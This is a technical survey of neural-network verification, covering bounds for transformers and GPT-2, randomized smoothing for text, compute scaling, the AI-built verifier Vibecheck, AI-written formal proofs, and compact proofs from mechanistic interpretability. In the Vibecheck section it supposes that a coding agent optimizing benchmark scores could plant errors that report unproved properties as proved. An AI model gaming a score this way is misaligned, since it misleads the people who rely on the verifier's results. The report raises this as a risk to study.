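Ladner and colleagues describe GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. It can split a neuron's range at a chosen point instead of only into active and inactive cases. Splitting ReLUs must end once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive. But a product or an exponential stays curved however narrow the range becomes, so further splits keep improving the bounds but may never make them exact.

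Softmax causes a separate loss of precision if a verifier ignores the fact that the weights add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to both equal 0.5. But the third weight is at least 0.2, so the first two add up to at most 0.8. Since the first is at least 0.5, the second is at most 0.3, and the difference between them is at least 0.2.

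Other verifiers describe the possible values with a zonotope, which writes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. The shared unknowns record that two numbers depend on the same input. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which used an extended form of zonotope. Zhang and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which also keep products of the unknowns. In the example with x², such a verifier can use the fact that a square is never negative to get the exact lower bound of 0 without splitting.

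### Normalization and long inputs

Most transformers also apply layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If a token has only two numbers, the result is (1, −1) when the first is larger and (−1, 1) when the second is, even if the difference is tiny. Engineers add a small constant to the variance, which turns this jump into a steep slope, but the bounds can still become very wide when the standard deviation may be close to zero. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that none of a token's d normalized numbers can exceed √(d − 1) in size, no matter how loose the bounds from earlier layers are. For GPT-2, with d = 768, this limit is about 28, while a typical value is about 1.

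Researchers often avoid the problem by changing the network. Liu and colleagues' main test networks leave out the division. The vision transformers in the annual competition use batch normalization, which is a fixed linear function once training ends. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a trained model of GPT-2's size and replaces all 25 layer normalization steps with fixed linear ones while training continues. The loss on web text rose by only 0.0087, to 3.2056. The model already used a piecewise linear substitute for softmax, so some of the operations that make transformers hard to verify seem to be optional, at least at that scale.

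Limiting the Lipschitz constant looks less promising for language. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that this limit forces attention to spread its weight too evenly for the many tasks that require the model to pick out particular tokens.

Long inputs add to the computation because n tokens have n² scores in every head, and each softmax weight depends on n of them. Recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, avoid the n² scores, but their bounds can lose precision over distance. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) changed the embedding of a single token up to 1,024 positions before the network's output. Interval bounds became useless at long distances for two older designs, the GRU and the LSTM. Zonotopes did little better. At distance 1,024, they certified at least a tenth of the radius they had certified for an adjacent token on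 none of the GRU's 50 documents and 24% of the LSTM's. Interval bounds stayed useful on two state-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network whose update rule suits such bounds.

### From sentiment classifiers to GPT-2

Most work on verifying transformers for text concerns classifiers that judge whether a review is positive. Liu and colleagues tested networks with one to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, on 1,400 problems in which the embedding of one word could change. They used optimized bounds to prove how far the embedding could move without changing the classification. This distance, or radius, was up to 3.6 times as large as the 2020 method could prove for six-layer networks, but little different for one-layer networks.

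On one dataset, both methods took well over a hundred times as long to find the largest provable radius for the six-layer network as for the one-layer network, even though neither uses branch and bound. The time rose from 0.06 seconds to 11 seconds for the older method, and from 6 seconds to 16 minutes for the optimized bounds.

Zhang and colleagues studied a much larger model, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. They asked whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when every number in every embedding changes by up to ε. Their procedure replaces the whole network with its linear approximation at the original input and allows for the approximation's error. It then compares the top token with the next 19 candidates and uses a coarser bound to exclude the other 50,237 tokens in the vocabulary.

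| ε | Certified | Unchanged under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 50 inputs, and the computation took about 22 seconds per input. The coarse bound on the unlikely tokens accounts for most of the drop at 0.002.

Zhang and colleagues call these certificates sound, but they rely on an estimated error allowance, so they are not proofs in the sense used for other verifiers. The allowance is estimated from random perturbations and multiplied by a safety factor of 2. When the factor was 1.5, attacks overturned two certificates. No attack has overturned one since, but that is evidence from testing, not a proof. A strict error bound exists, but on a small four-layer transformer it was 75 to 2,000 times as large as the estimate. With a bound that loose, probably nothing could be certified on GPT-2.

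Their results for attention inside the model become less precise as depth and size increase. They checked whether each token's largest attention weight stays on the same token, using eight-token inputs.

| Model and layer | ε | Certified | Unchanged under attack | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
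| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 s |

GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, nearly three times as many as GPT-2 small, but the calculation took about 120 times as long and left a wider gap even at half the radius. In the second layer of the small model, interval bounds certified 26.9% and CROWN, which uses linear bounds, certified only 0.2%, so linear bounds can do worse than intervals on real models too.

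### Embeddings are not sentences

Zhang and colleagues certify GPT-2 against small continuous changes to its embeddings, but a user can only type tokens. They calculate that their radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified sets contain no sentence except the original. Such a certificate shows that the calculation is numerically stable, but it does not protect against changing even one word.

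One remedy is to choose a set that fits real sentences. Liu and colleagues point to work that draws a box around the embeddings of meaningful variants. Zhang and colleagues built a set containing five paraphrases of a sentence and everything between them, which was up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual set. On one attention head of BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters, they could certify the position of the largest attention weight for only about half of the tokens.

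The safeNLP benchmark avoids attention by verifying only small classifiers, which receive the embedding of a whole sentence from a separate language model. The proofs don't cover that language model, so a rephrased sentence may have an embedding outside the verified box.

Randomized smoothing can give guarantees about actual edits. Suppose that AdaptDel, the text method by Huang and colleagues mentioned earlier, deletes each token with probability p, and that an attacker replaces r tokens. With probability pʳ, the deletions remove all r replaced tokens, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. If the winning class had a share μ of the original vote, its share after the attack is therefore at least

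μ − (1 − pʳ).

The answer cannot change while this is above one half. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, the certificate covers six replaced tokens, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. The classifier then sees only a tenth of the text, which is easier to work with for a long email than for a short review. AdaptDel therefore deletes a larger share of longer texts. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts tokens also changes p.

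Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, for spam detection and three other classification tasks. Compared with earlier smoothing methods, AdaptDel raised the average certified radius by more than 50%, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a rough measure of how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" into a review can reverse its meaning with one edit, and a certificate then guarantees that the classifier gives the old answer. A paraphrase with the same meaning may need more edits than the certificate covers.

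### How far this is from current models

The table compares the largest systems of each kind. The size of the six-layer classifier is a rough estimate based on its layer widths and excludes the word embeddings.

| System | Parameters | What stays the same | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition vision transformers | Up to 76,000 | Class of an image, under small pixel changes | Proof |
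| Six-layer sentiment classifier | About 9 million | Sentiment, when one embedding changes | Proof |
| RoBERTa with AdaptDel | 125 million or more | Class chosen by vote, after a few edits | High probability |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Next token, under tiny embedding changes | Estimated error bound |

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small and 100,000 times as many as the six-layer classifier. The vision transformers are even smaller than the classifier, and many of their verification instances remain unsolved.

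Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty, as earlier sections showed, so these ratios do not indicate how much harder a current model would be to verify. But the usual ways to make large networks easy to verify, such as allowing only a few inputs to vary or training for tight bounds, have not produced a verified general-purpose language model.

### Stability and behaviour

Nearly all of these specifications require only that the output stay stable under small changes to the input, whereas a rule such as "never give dangerous medical advice" restricts the content of the output. If a model answers a prompt with dangerous advice, a stability certificate for that prompt guarantees that it gives the same advice for slightly different prompts.

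The rule also has to hold for every prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier that can only run the model would have to try every text in the worst case. It recommends limiting specifications to sets of texts with a compact description, such as all texts matching a pattern. A verifier that examines the weights need not try texts one by one, since interval bounds already cover infinitely many images at once. However, a box that contains the whole vocabulary at every position is far larger than the sets for which current bounds are useful.

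Generating a reply also takes many runs of the model, because each new token becomes part of the next input. If the bounds allow ten possible tokens at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so the verifier has to check them in groups. Certificates for a single next token do not solve this problem. Someone would also have to define "dangerous" precisely enough for a program to check.

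A few specifications for text go somewhat beyond stability. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes one that requires a classifier not to become more confident as words are removed from its input. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) use zonotopes to certify a form of fairness when words change. These requirements compare a model's outputs on related inputs, so nobody has to define a good answer. However, a model that meets them can still give bad advice.

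## What more computing power buys

A thousandfold increase in computing power might let a verifier handle a network with a thousand times as many parameters, or one with only ten more unstable neurons. The gain depends on how quickly the computation needed for a proof grows with the size of the problem, and this growth rate varies even between parts of the same verifier.

### Exponential and polynomial growth

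If every extra split doubles the number of cases, a computer a thousand times as fast can search about ten splits deeper in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the number of cases by 1,024. If running time instead grows polynomially with the size of the problem, the same computer can often handle a much larger problem. The table applies this reasoning to methods from earlier sections.

| Task | How the cost grows | What 1,000 times the computing power allows |
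|---|---|---|
| Certifying more test images | With the number of images | 1,000 times as many images |
| IBP on a larger network | With the number of parameters | 1,000 times as many parameters |
| CROWN on a wider network | With the parameters to the power 1.5 | 100 times as many parameters |
| CROWN on a deeper network | With the square of the parameters | 32 times as many parameters |
| Listing all linear pieces of a network shaped like ACAS Xu | With the layer width to the power 30 | Layers 26% wider |
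| Splitting on every unstable neuron | Doubles with each neuron | 10 more unstable neurons |

The CROWN rows follow from the method's operation count, which grows like L²n³ for L layers of n neurons, while the number of parameters grows like Ln². The ACAS Xu row shows that polynomial growth can also be too steep for faster computers to help much. With six hidden layers and five inputs, the exponent on layer width is 30, so a computer a thousand times faster could only handle layers of 63 neurons instead of 50.

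Current hardware could compute bounds for a network as large as a current language model. A fully connected network with 100 layers of 100,000 neurons has a trillion parameters, and CROWN would need roughly 10¹⁹ multiplications to bound it on one input set. A modern AI chip performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations per second, depending on numerical precision, so one chip would take between three hours and a little over a day, provided it could load the weights fast enough. But unless training had kept the bounds tight, they would be far too loose to prove anything, and tightening them would require splits.

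### What tighter bounds change

Verifiers rarely need a split for every unstable neuron, since one split often settles many others. Suppose the work doubles with every s additional unstable neurons. A network with k of them then takes

c × 2^(k/s)

seconds, where c is the time for a network with almost none. Faster hardware lowers c. Tighter bounds close cases earlier, which raises s, and they also lower k by proving that some neurons are stable after all. The next table shows what this does to a network with 1,000 unstable neurons. The values of s are only illustrations, and real growth is less regular.

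| Neurons per doubling (s) | Work, as a multiple of c | Extra neurons that 1,000 times the computing power allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³⁰¹ | 10 |
| 25 | 10¹² | 250 |
| 50 | 10⁶ | 500 |
| 100 | 10³ | 1,000 |

Raising s from 25 to 50 cuts the computation by a factor of a million here, and by a factor of 10¹² on a network with 2,000 unstable neurons. A faster computer gives the same speedup at every network size. Faster hardware also helps more when the bounds are good, as the last column shows, so improvements in hardware and algorithms reinforce each other.

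Tighter bounds usually take longer to compute, which can use up most of the gain on problems of moderate size. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a collection of published results, lists results for the clipping method of Zhou and colleagues on 40 questions about the stability of small neural controllers. Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million, a factor of 27, or almost five levels of splitting. The time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds, because each subproblem took about twenty times as long.

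A technique that needs less computation can be the better choice. Complete clipping slowed verification on the benchmark of networks for computer systems. According to Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*, a version of relaxed clipping removed nearly as many subproblems there, and the time fell from 1,581 to 1,166 seconds. The extra computation per subproblem stays roughly constant, while the number of subproblems removed can grow with the depth of the search. This would explain why complete clipping helped most on the quadrotor proof, which took 22 hours.

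Running methods in a good order can also save time. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) ran a fast linear relaxation first and used a slower, usually tighter one only on images the first had failed to certify. On one MNIST network, the slow method alone took 156 minutes and certified 22% of the images, while the combination took 72 minutes and certified 36%. In theory the slow method should have certified everything the fast one did, but its solver often failed to converge. The networks in the paper's analysis have one hidden layer, so the size of this gain may not carry over to deep networks.

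### Computing power against network size

How quickly computing power grows depends on whether the budget grows as well. In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Most of that growth came from buying more chips and running them for longer. Growth is slower on a fixed budget. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that the number of operations per second a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years.

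Over ten years, a fixed budget would therefore buy 16 times as much computation, or four more levels of splitting. A budget that grew as fast as spending on frontier training would buy about three million times as much, or 22 more levels.

Networks have grown as well. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025, which is growth of roughly 2.8 times per year. If this growth came from wider layers, the computation CROWN needs would rise between four and five times a year. Even a polynomial-time method would therefore only just keep up, and only if its users increased their spending as fast as AI companies have. With a fixed budget, it would fall further behind every year.

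Verification researchers use very little computing power. The time limits for the 2026 competition's regular track add up to 132 hours per tool, less than six days on a single cloud machine. Even so, Ladner and colleagues say that running every tool on rented machines is expensive, and they published their evaluation platform partly so that teams could test on their own servers. An AI company could easily spend a thousand times as much on computing.

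The competition's graphics processor can perform about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the average question, with a limit of 141 seconds, can use at most about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. Applying that much computation to one competition question would be a five-billion-fold increase, enough for 32 more levels of splitting. A hundred times as much computation as GPT-4's training would add fewer than seven levels beyond that.

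If the work doubled with every 50 unstable neurons, 32 doublings of computing power would let verifiers handle about 1,600 more of them. That could be enough to settle many of the image questions that now time out, but it would still be far short of what networks with millions of unstable neurons require.

### Hardware and algorithms in related solvers

Two studies of older kinds of solvers have separated the effects of hardware and algorithms. One concerns SAT solvers, which work on logic puzzles such as 3-SAT. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran twenty-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on twenty-year-old computers. They concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

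In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Thorsten Koch, Timo Berthold and colleagues similarly compared optimization solver software from around 2001 with versions from around 2020.

| Problem | Faster through hardware | Faster through algorithms | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 20 times | 9 times | 180 times |
| Mixed integer programs | 20 times | 50 times | 1,000 times |

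Neural network verification is more like mixed integer programming than linear programming. Mixed integer programming solvers also use branch and bound, relaxations and cutting planes, and α,β-CROWN still calls one for some smaller networks. Linear programs take polynomial time and involve no search, and algorithms contributed less there than in mixed integer programming. This fits the idea that better algorithms help most where they can shrink a search tree, but two kinds of problem are too few to establish it.

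Solvers have improved by more than the ten extra splits that a thousandfold speedup suggests. Koch and colleagues point out that new solvers can solve within seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time. Nobody can calculate a speedup for a problem the old software never solved, so average speedups leave out the largest gains. Speedups also vary enormously between problems.

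There seems to be no such study for neural network verifiers, though it would be easy to do. The code that the α,β-CROWN team submitted in different years is public, so someone could run an old version and a new one on both an old machine and a new one. Until then, the best evidence is that α,β-CROWN gained little on most image benchmarks between 2025 and 2026, when the hardware stayed the same.

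### Moving bounds to graphics processors

The field's largest one-off gain from hardware came when researchers moved bound computations from CPUs to GPUs. GPUPoly, which Christoph Müller and colleagues presented in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021), computes DeepPoly-style bounds on a GPU. It proved the robustness of a 34-layer residual network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. A proof this fast is possible only when the bounds suffice without splitting the problem into cases.

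The 2021 paper that introduced β-CROWN reported that its branch-and-bound method ran up to a thousand times faster than methods that call a linear programming solver for each case. The speedup came from the algorithm as well as the hardware, because graphics processors handle β-CROWN's matrix operations much better than the long sequences of dependent steps in a linear programming solver.

Verification software can now put hundreds of thousands of subproblems into one batch, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin. The eight highest-placed tools in the 2026 competition all ran on the machine with the newer graphics processor, although NNV uses that processor for only one of its methods. The switch from ordinary processors to graphics processors was a one-time gain, so future hardware gains will have to come from faster chips or more of them.

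### Two processors for one network

A larger network may not fit into the memory of a single graphics processor, and running the verification for longer does not solve this. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to overcome this limit with two techniques developed for training large models, using a pair of processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculation itself. With two processors, each holds half of every weight matrix and half of the coefficient matrices that CROWN carries backward through the network. For a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this reduced the peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes.

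In deeper networks, using IBP for some hidden neurons caused the errors described earlier, which reached 792 with six layers. Tensor parallelism in this form is therefore useful mainly for shallow networks.

The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage. Each processor keeps half of every weight matrix. Just before computing a layer, the processors exchange halves so that both have the full matrix, and afterwards they delete the half they received. The arithmetic is the same as on one processor, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. The table gives the memory per processor in gigabytes.

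| Network | Before bounding, one processor | Before bounding, two | Peak, one processor | Peak, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 4,096 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 4 layers, width 8,192 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 14.8 | 9.8 |
| 8 layers, width 4,096 | 9.7 | 0.9 | 16.7 | 10.2 |

Memory use before bounding falls by more than half, which is more than splitting the weights in two can explain. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the rest to extra buffers that the ordinary version creates and theirs avoids, so part of the saving might also be possible on one processor.

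The peak falls by only 34% to 39%, because both processors still hold complete coefficient matrices. With d weight matrices of size h × h, and C coefficient matrices in memory at once, a single processor needs about (d + C)h² numbers. With P processors, each needs about

(d/P + 1 + C)h².

Only the first term shrinks as P grows. If d is 8 and C is 4, one processor needs 12h², two need 9h² each, and a hundred still need just over 5h² each.

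Splitting the weights across two processors saved no memory during branch and bound, because the verifier keeps a separate set of adjustable slopes for every subproblem in the batch. For a six-layer digit classifier, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. With 4,096 subproblems per batch, peak memory was 1,537 megabytes on one processor and 1,541 megabytes on each of two. Judging by the difference between batches of 512 and 4,096, each subproblem takes about 0.37 megabytes, so all the network's weights use about as much memory as four subproblems.

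In the larger CIFAR-100 network from the competition, the slopes also took up far more memory than the weights, at more than 4 gigabytes compared with about 95 megabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between processors.

Smaller batches would also save memory but would require more rounds. With many processors, it is more natural to give each one different subproblems, since the cases of a split do not depend on each other. Vorobyov and Ilyushin mention earlier work on this and name it as a goal. At best, 1,024 processors would finish 1,024 times as fast as one, which again allows ten more levels of splitting in the same time.

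Their experiment measured memory, not speed. Differences in workload can easily distort such comparisons. Early runs suggested a 27-fold advantage for two processors, but the single-processor version was using different batch sizes and pruning rules. The advantage disappeared when the workloads were identical.

### Longer time limits

A user can also get more computation by letting the verifier run longer. If each split doubles the number of cases, a time limit ten times longer allows about 3.3 more levels of splitting. If the depth required is also spread evenly across a set of questions, each tenfold increase in time settles about the same number of additional questions. Going from 100 to 1,000 seconds then settles about as many new questions as going from 10 to 100, but takes ten times as long.

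The benchmark built from Kaulen's certified networks gives some evidence about the harder questions in this range. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the benchmark's 60 questions, with a time limit that averaged 360 seconds. At least 14 of those 38 had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out in Kaulen's earlier runs, so the extra time helped. But because Kaulen selected the questions by running time, we can't use these results to estimate what share of all questions a longer limit would settle.

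In Kaulen's full test sets, 2,994 questions timed out at 1,000 seconds. Raising the limit to 10,000 seconds for these questions could take up to 312 more days on one machine, or seven and a half hours on a thousand machines. A large company could afford this, and it might settle many of the questions. A limit of 100,000 seconds could take up to nine and a half years on one machine.

Verification time already affects what researchers can study. When Kaulen and colleagues searched for the best training settings, running a complete verifier on every network they tried would have taken too long, so they ranked the candidates with a fast incomplete one. The standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had 658 timeouts of 1,000 seconds each, which took more than seven days in total. A search over 300 similar networks would use over six years of machine time on cases the verifier could not resolve. With more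 computing power, researchers could choose networks by what a complete verifier can prove about them.

### A verifier written with AI

Computing power can also run AI systems that do the work of programmers and researchers. The clearest example is Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that people direct an AI system in ordinary language and let it write the program.

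| Tool | Score, regular track | Questions solved | Known wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |

Vibecheck scored 97% of the winner's total and beat every other tool by a wide margin, including several that research groups had developed for years. One of these was nnenum, an older verifier from Bak's own group. Comparing Vibecheck with nnenum exaggerates the effect of AI, because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and entered only about half of the benchmarks.

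Tuning to familiar benchmarks probably doesn't fully explain Vibecheck's strong performance. In the competition's extended track, where four of the six benchmarks were new in 2026, Vibecheck scored 574 out of 600. PyRAT came third with 478. However, the teams saw the new benchmarks before submitting their tools, so this was not a test on unseen problems.

Most of Vibecheck's methods were already in the literature, including zonotopes, mixed integer programming, and adjustable slopes in the style of α-CROWN. Wehbe and Bak say that its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors is "maybe new". They were also unusually well placed to direct the work, since Bak has written verifiers before and helps organize the competition. Vibecheck therefore shows that two experts with an AI system can nearly match the best existing tool in two months. It is weaker evidence that AI can advance the state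 of the art, because it did not solve more than that tool overall.

Verifiers suit AI programmers in one respect, because an agent can test every change by running the program on public benchmarks and counting the questions it solves. The agent can also check each counterexample by running the network. False proofs are harder to notice. An agent that optimizes the number of solved questions could introduce a subtle error that raises the score by making the program report properties as proved when it hasn't proved them. The competition found no wrong answers from Vibecheck, which is encouraging, but most benchmarks have few questions with known answers.

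### AI-written proofs

AI systems have also started to write very long formal proofs, which could remove the need to trust a verifier's code. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such projects used to take experts years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

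A neural network verifier is also a program, and if an AI system could prove that it never reports a false specification as proved, users could rely on all of its results without checking a separate certificate for each. This would be harder than proving a few security properties, because the proof would have to cover the mathematics of the bounds, the rounding, and the code that runs on graphics processors. But it would be needed only once per version of the verifier, and its difficulty wouldn't depend on the size of the networks.

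Computers can now check very long proofs. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is 17.4 million lines of Lean and that six checking programs have accepted it. But these programs can't catch a correct proof of the wrong theorem. According to the same article, about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files that accompanied OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. The risk is at least as great for neural networks, because people struggle to write down what "dangerous advice" means.

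Proofs about networks can also be much longer than these. The quadrotor proof concerns a single small controller but had 1.1 billion subproblems. At one line per subproblem, it would be about 63 times as long as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and six times as long as the proofs for all 123 libraries. A mathematical proof can be short because one argument covers infinitely many numbers at once, whereas branch and bound checks the cases one by one.

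An AI system might find shorter arguments, or better bounds and splitting rules. The worst-case difficulty would remain, because the hardness theorems apply to every algorithm, including an AI system that searches for proofs and any method it invents. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't change this, because it would settle one statement, while the theorems concern how proof length grows over an infinite family of networks.

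Those theorems don't rule out faster algorithms for trained networks, so faster algorithmic progress could matter a great deal there. Better algorithms made mixed integer programming 50 times faster in about twenty years. If AI researchers achieved the same gain for verification every year for ten years, verification would become about 10¹⁷ times faster, which is 56 doublings. If that progress only made each case faster to process, it would allow about 2,800 more unstable neurons in a network where the work doubles with every 50 of them, and 56 more in a network where it doubles with every one. To get much further, the new algorithms would have to slow the growth in the number of cases.

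## Proofs based on an explanation of how the network works

Branch and bound follows the same procedure whatever a network has learned to compute. Someone who knows which algorithm a network uses can sometimes write a much shorter proof about it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find these algorithms by reverse engineering trained networks.

### Counting the steps on a small circuit

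Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, gives a simple example in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). A circuit has eight inputs, each true or false. Each half of the circuit combines all eight inputs through seven AND or OR gates, arranged like a knockout tournament, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it always outputs TRUE.

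A brute-force proof runs the circuit on all 256 inputs. With 15 AND and OR gates, this takes 3,840 gate evaluations.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so swapping every AND with an OR and flipping every input negates a whole half. Confirming this takes 23 checks:

- The seven pairs of corresponding gates must be opposites.
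- Of the eight pairs of input wires, exactly one wire in each pair must have a NOT gate.
- The seven later pairs of wires must match.
- The final gate must be an OR.

For any statement, either it or its negation is true, so the output is always TRUE. For such a circuit with n inputs, brute force takes 2ⁿ(2n − 1) evaluations and the structural proof takes 3n − 1 checks. With 16 inputs, that is about two million evaluations compared with 47 checks.

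The short proof works because the explanation fits the circuit perfectly. Explanations of trained networks are only approximately right, and a proof has to account for the difference between the explanation and the network.

### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this approach on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds. Each has one attention head, no ReLU layers and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

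The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7 almost all the weight goes to the 50.

The specification is that the network answers correctly on at least a given share of all sequences. Unlike local robustness, this covers the whole input space, but a proof of 95% accuracy still allows errors on up to 5% of sequences. Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this architecture, and the second is a record of that calculation on one network's weights. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, not counting the work of finding the explanation.

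"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compares 102 proof strategies, including brute force. The second-longest proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't distort the output more than repeating the worst of them would. Checking 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7 therefore covers 12, 50, 31, 7, and the proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. If the calculation also assumes the worst order, about 179,000 cases remain. Storing intermediate results reduces the work further.

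The other 100 strategies also use the fact that attention gives more weight to larger numbers. A number well below the maximum gets so little weight that the proof can assume the worst case for what the head copies from it. These proofs count a sequence as wrong if its second-largest number is too close to the largest. For the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this rule counted about 7% of sequences as wrong.

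| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 3 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | 2 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Also bound the noise in the attention scores without multiplying matrices | 2 × 10⁶ | 31.6% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The bounds weaken quickly in the proofs after that. The last step saves almost nothing in a network of this size, though it would save more in a larger one.

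Some of the loss comes from adding up worst cases that cannot occur together, as in interval bounds. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average of one quantity into the other before bounding the two separately. Without this trick, the third proof's bound would fall from 70.2% to 34.9%.

The structural proofs scale to longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The three-number proof took under two minutes on these networks and established an average accuracy of 88.4%.

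### Noise that the explanation leaves out

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The strongest pattern in the product, about 620 times as strong as the next, is that the score rises with the size of the number. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainder looked like random noise.

In the network studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score, so the noise is too weak to reverse the order of even neighbouring numbers. But calculating the 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which shorter proofs are meant to avoid.

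Bounding each matrix separately gives much worse results. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector gives a bound of 43, enough to outweigh a lead of six whole numbers. A measure of matrix size that needs less computation gives 2,732, far more than the difference of about 440 between the scores for 0 and 63. The best shortcut found gives 5.67.

These bounds are loose for the same reason that a product of Lipschitz constants is loose. The direction that one matrix stretches most is rarely the direction that the next one stretches most. But proving that these directions do not line up for four particular matrices can take as much work as multiplying the matrices. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up.

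### From 8,000 parameters to language models

Later work has applied the idea to other tasks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two permutations of five objects. Their verifier takes a proposed explanation as input and must remain sound even if that explanation is false. It uses the explanation to build an idealized network, calculates the margin by which that network scores the right answer above the others, and bounds how far the real network can differ from the idealized one.

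This ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations, and it proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier groups had published conflicting explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either explanation. A proof can therefore test an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to measure how accurate and simple an explanation is.

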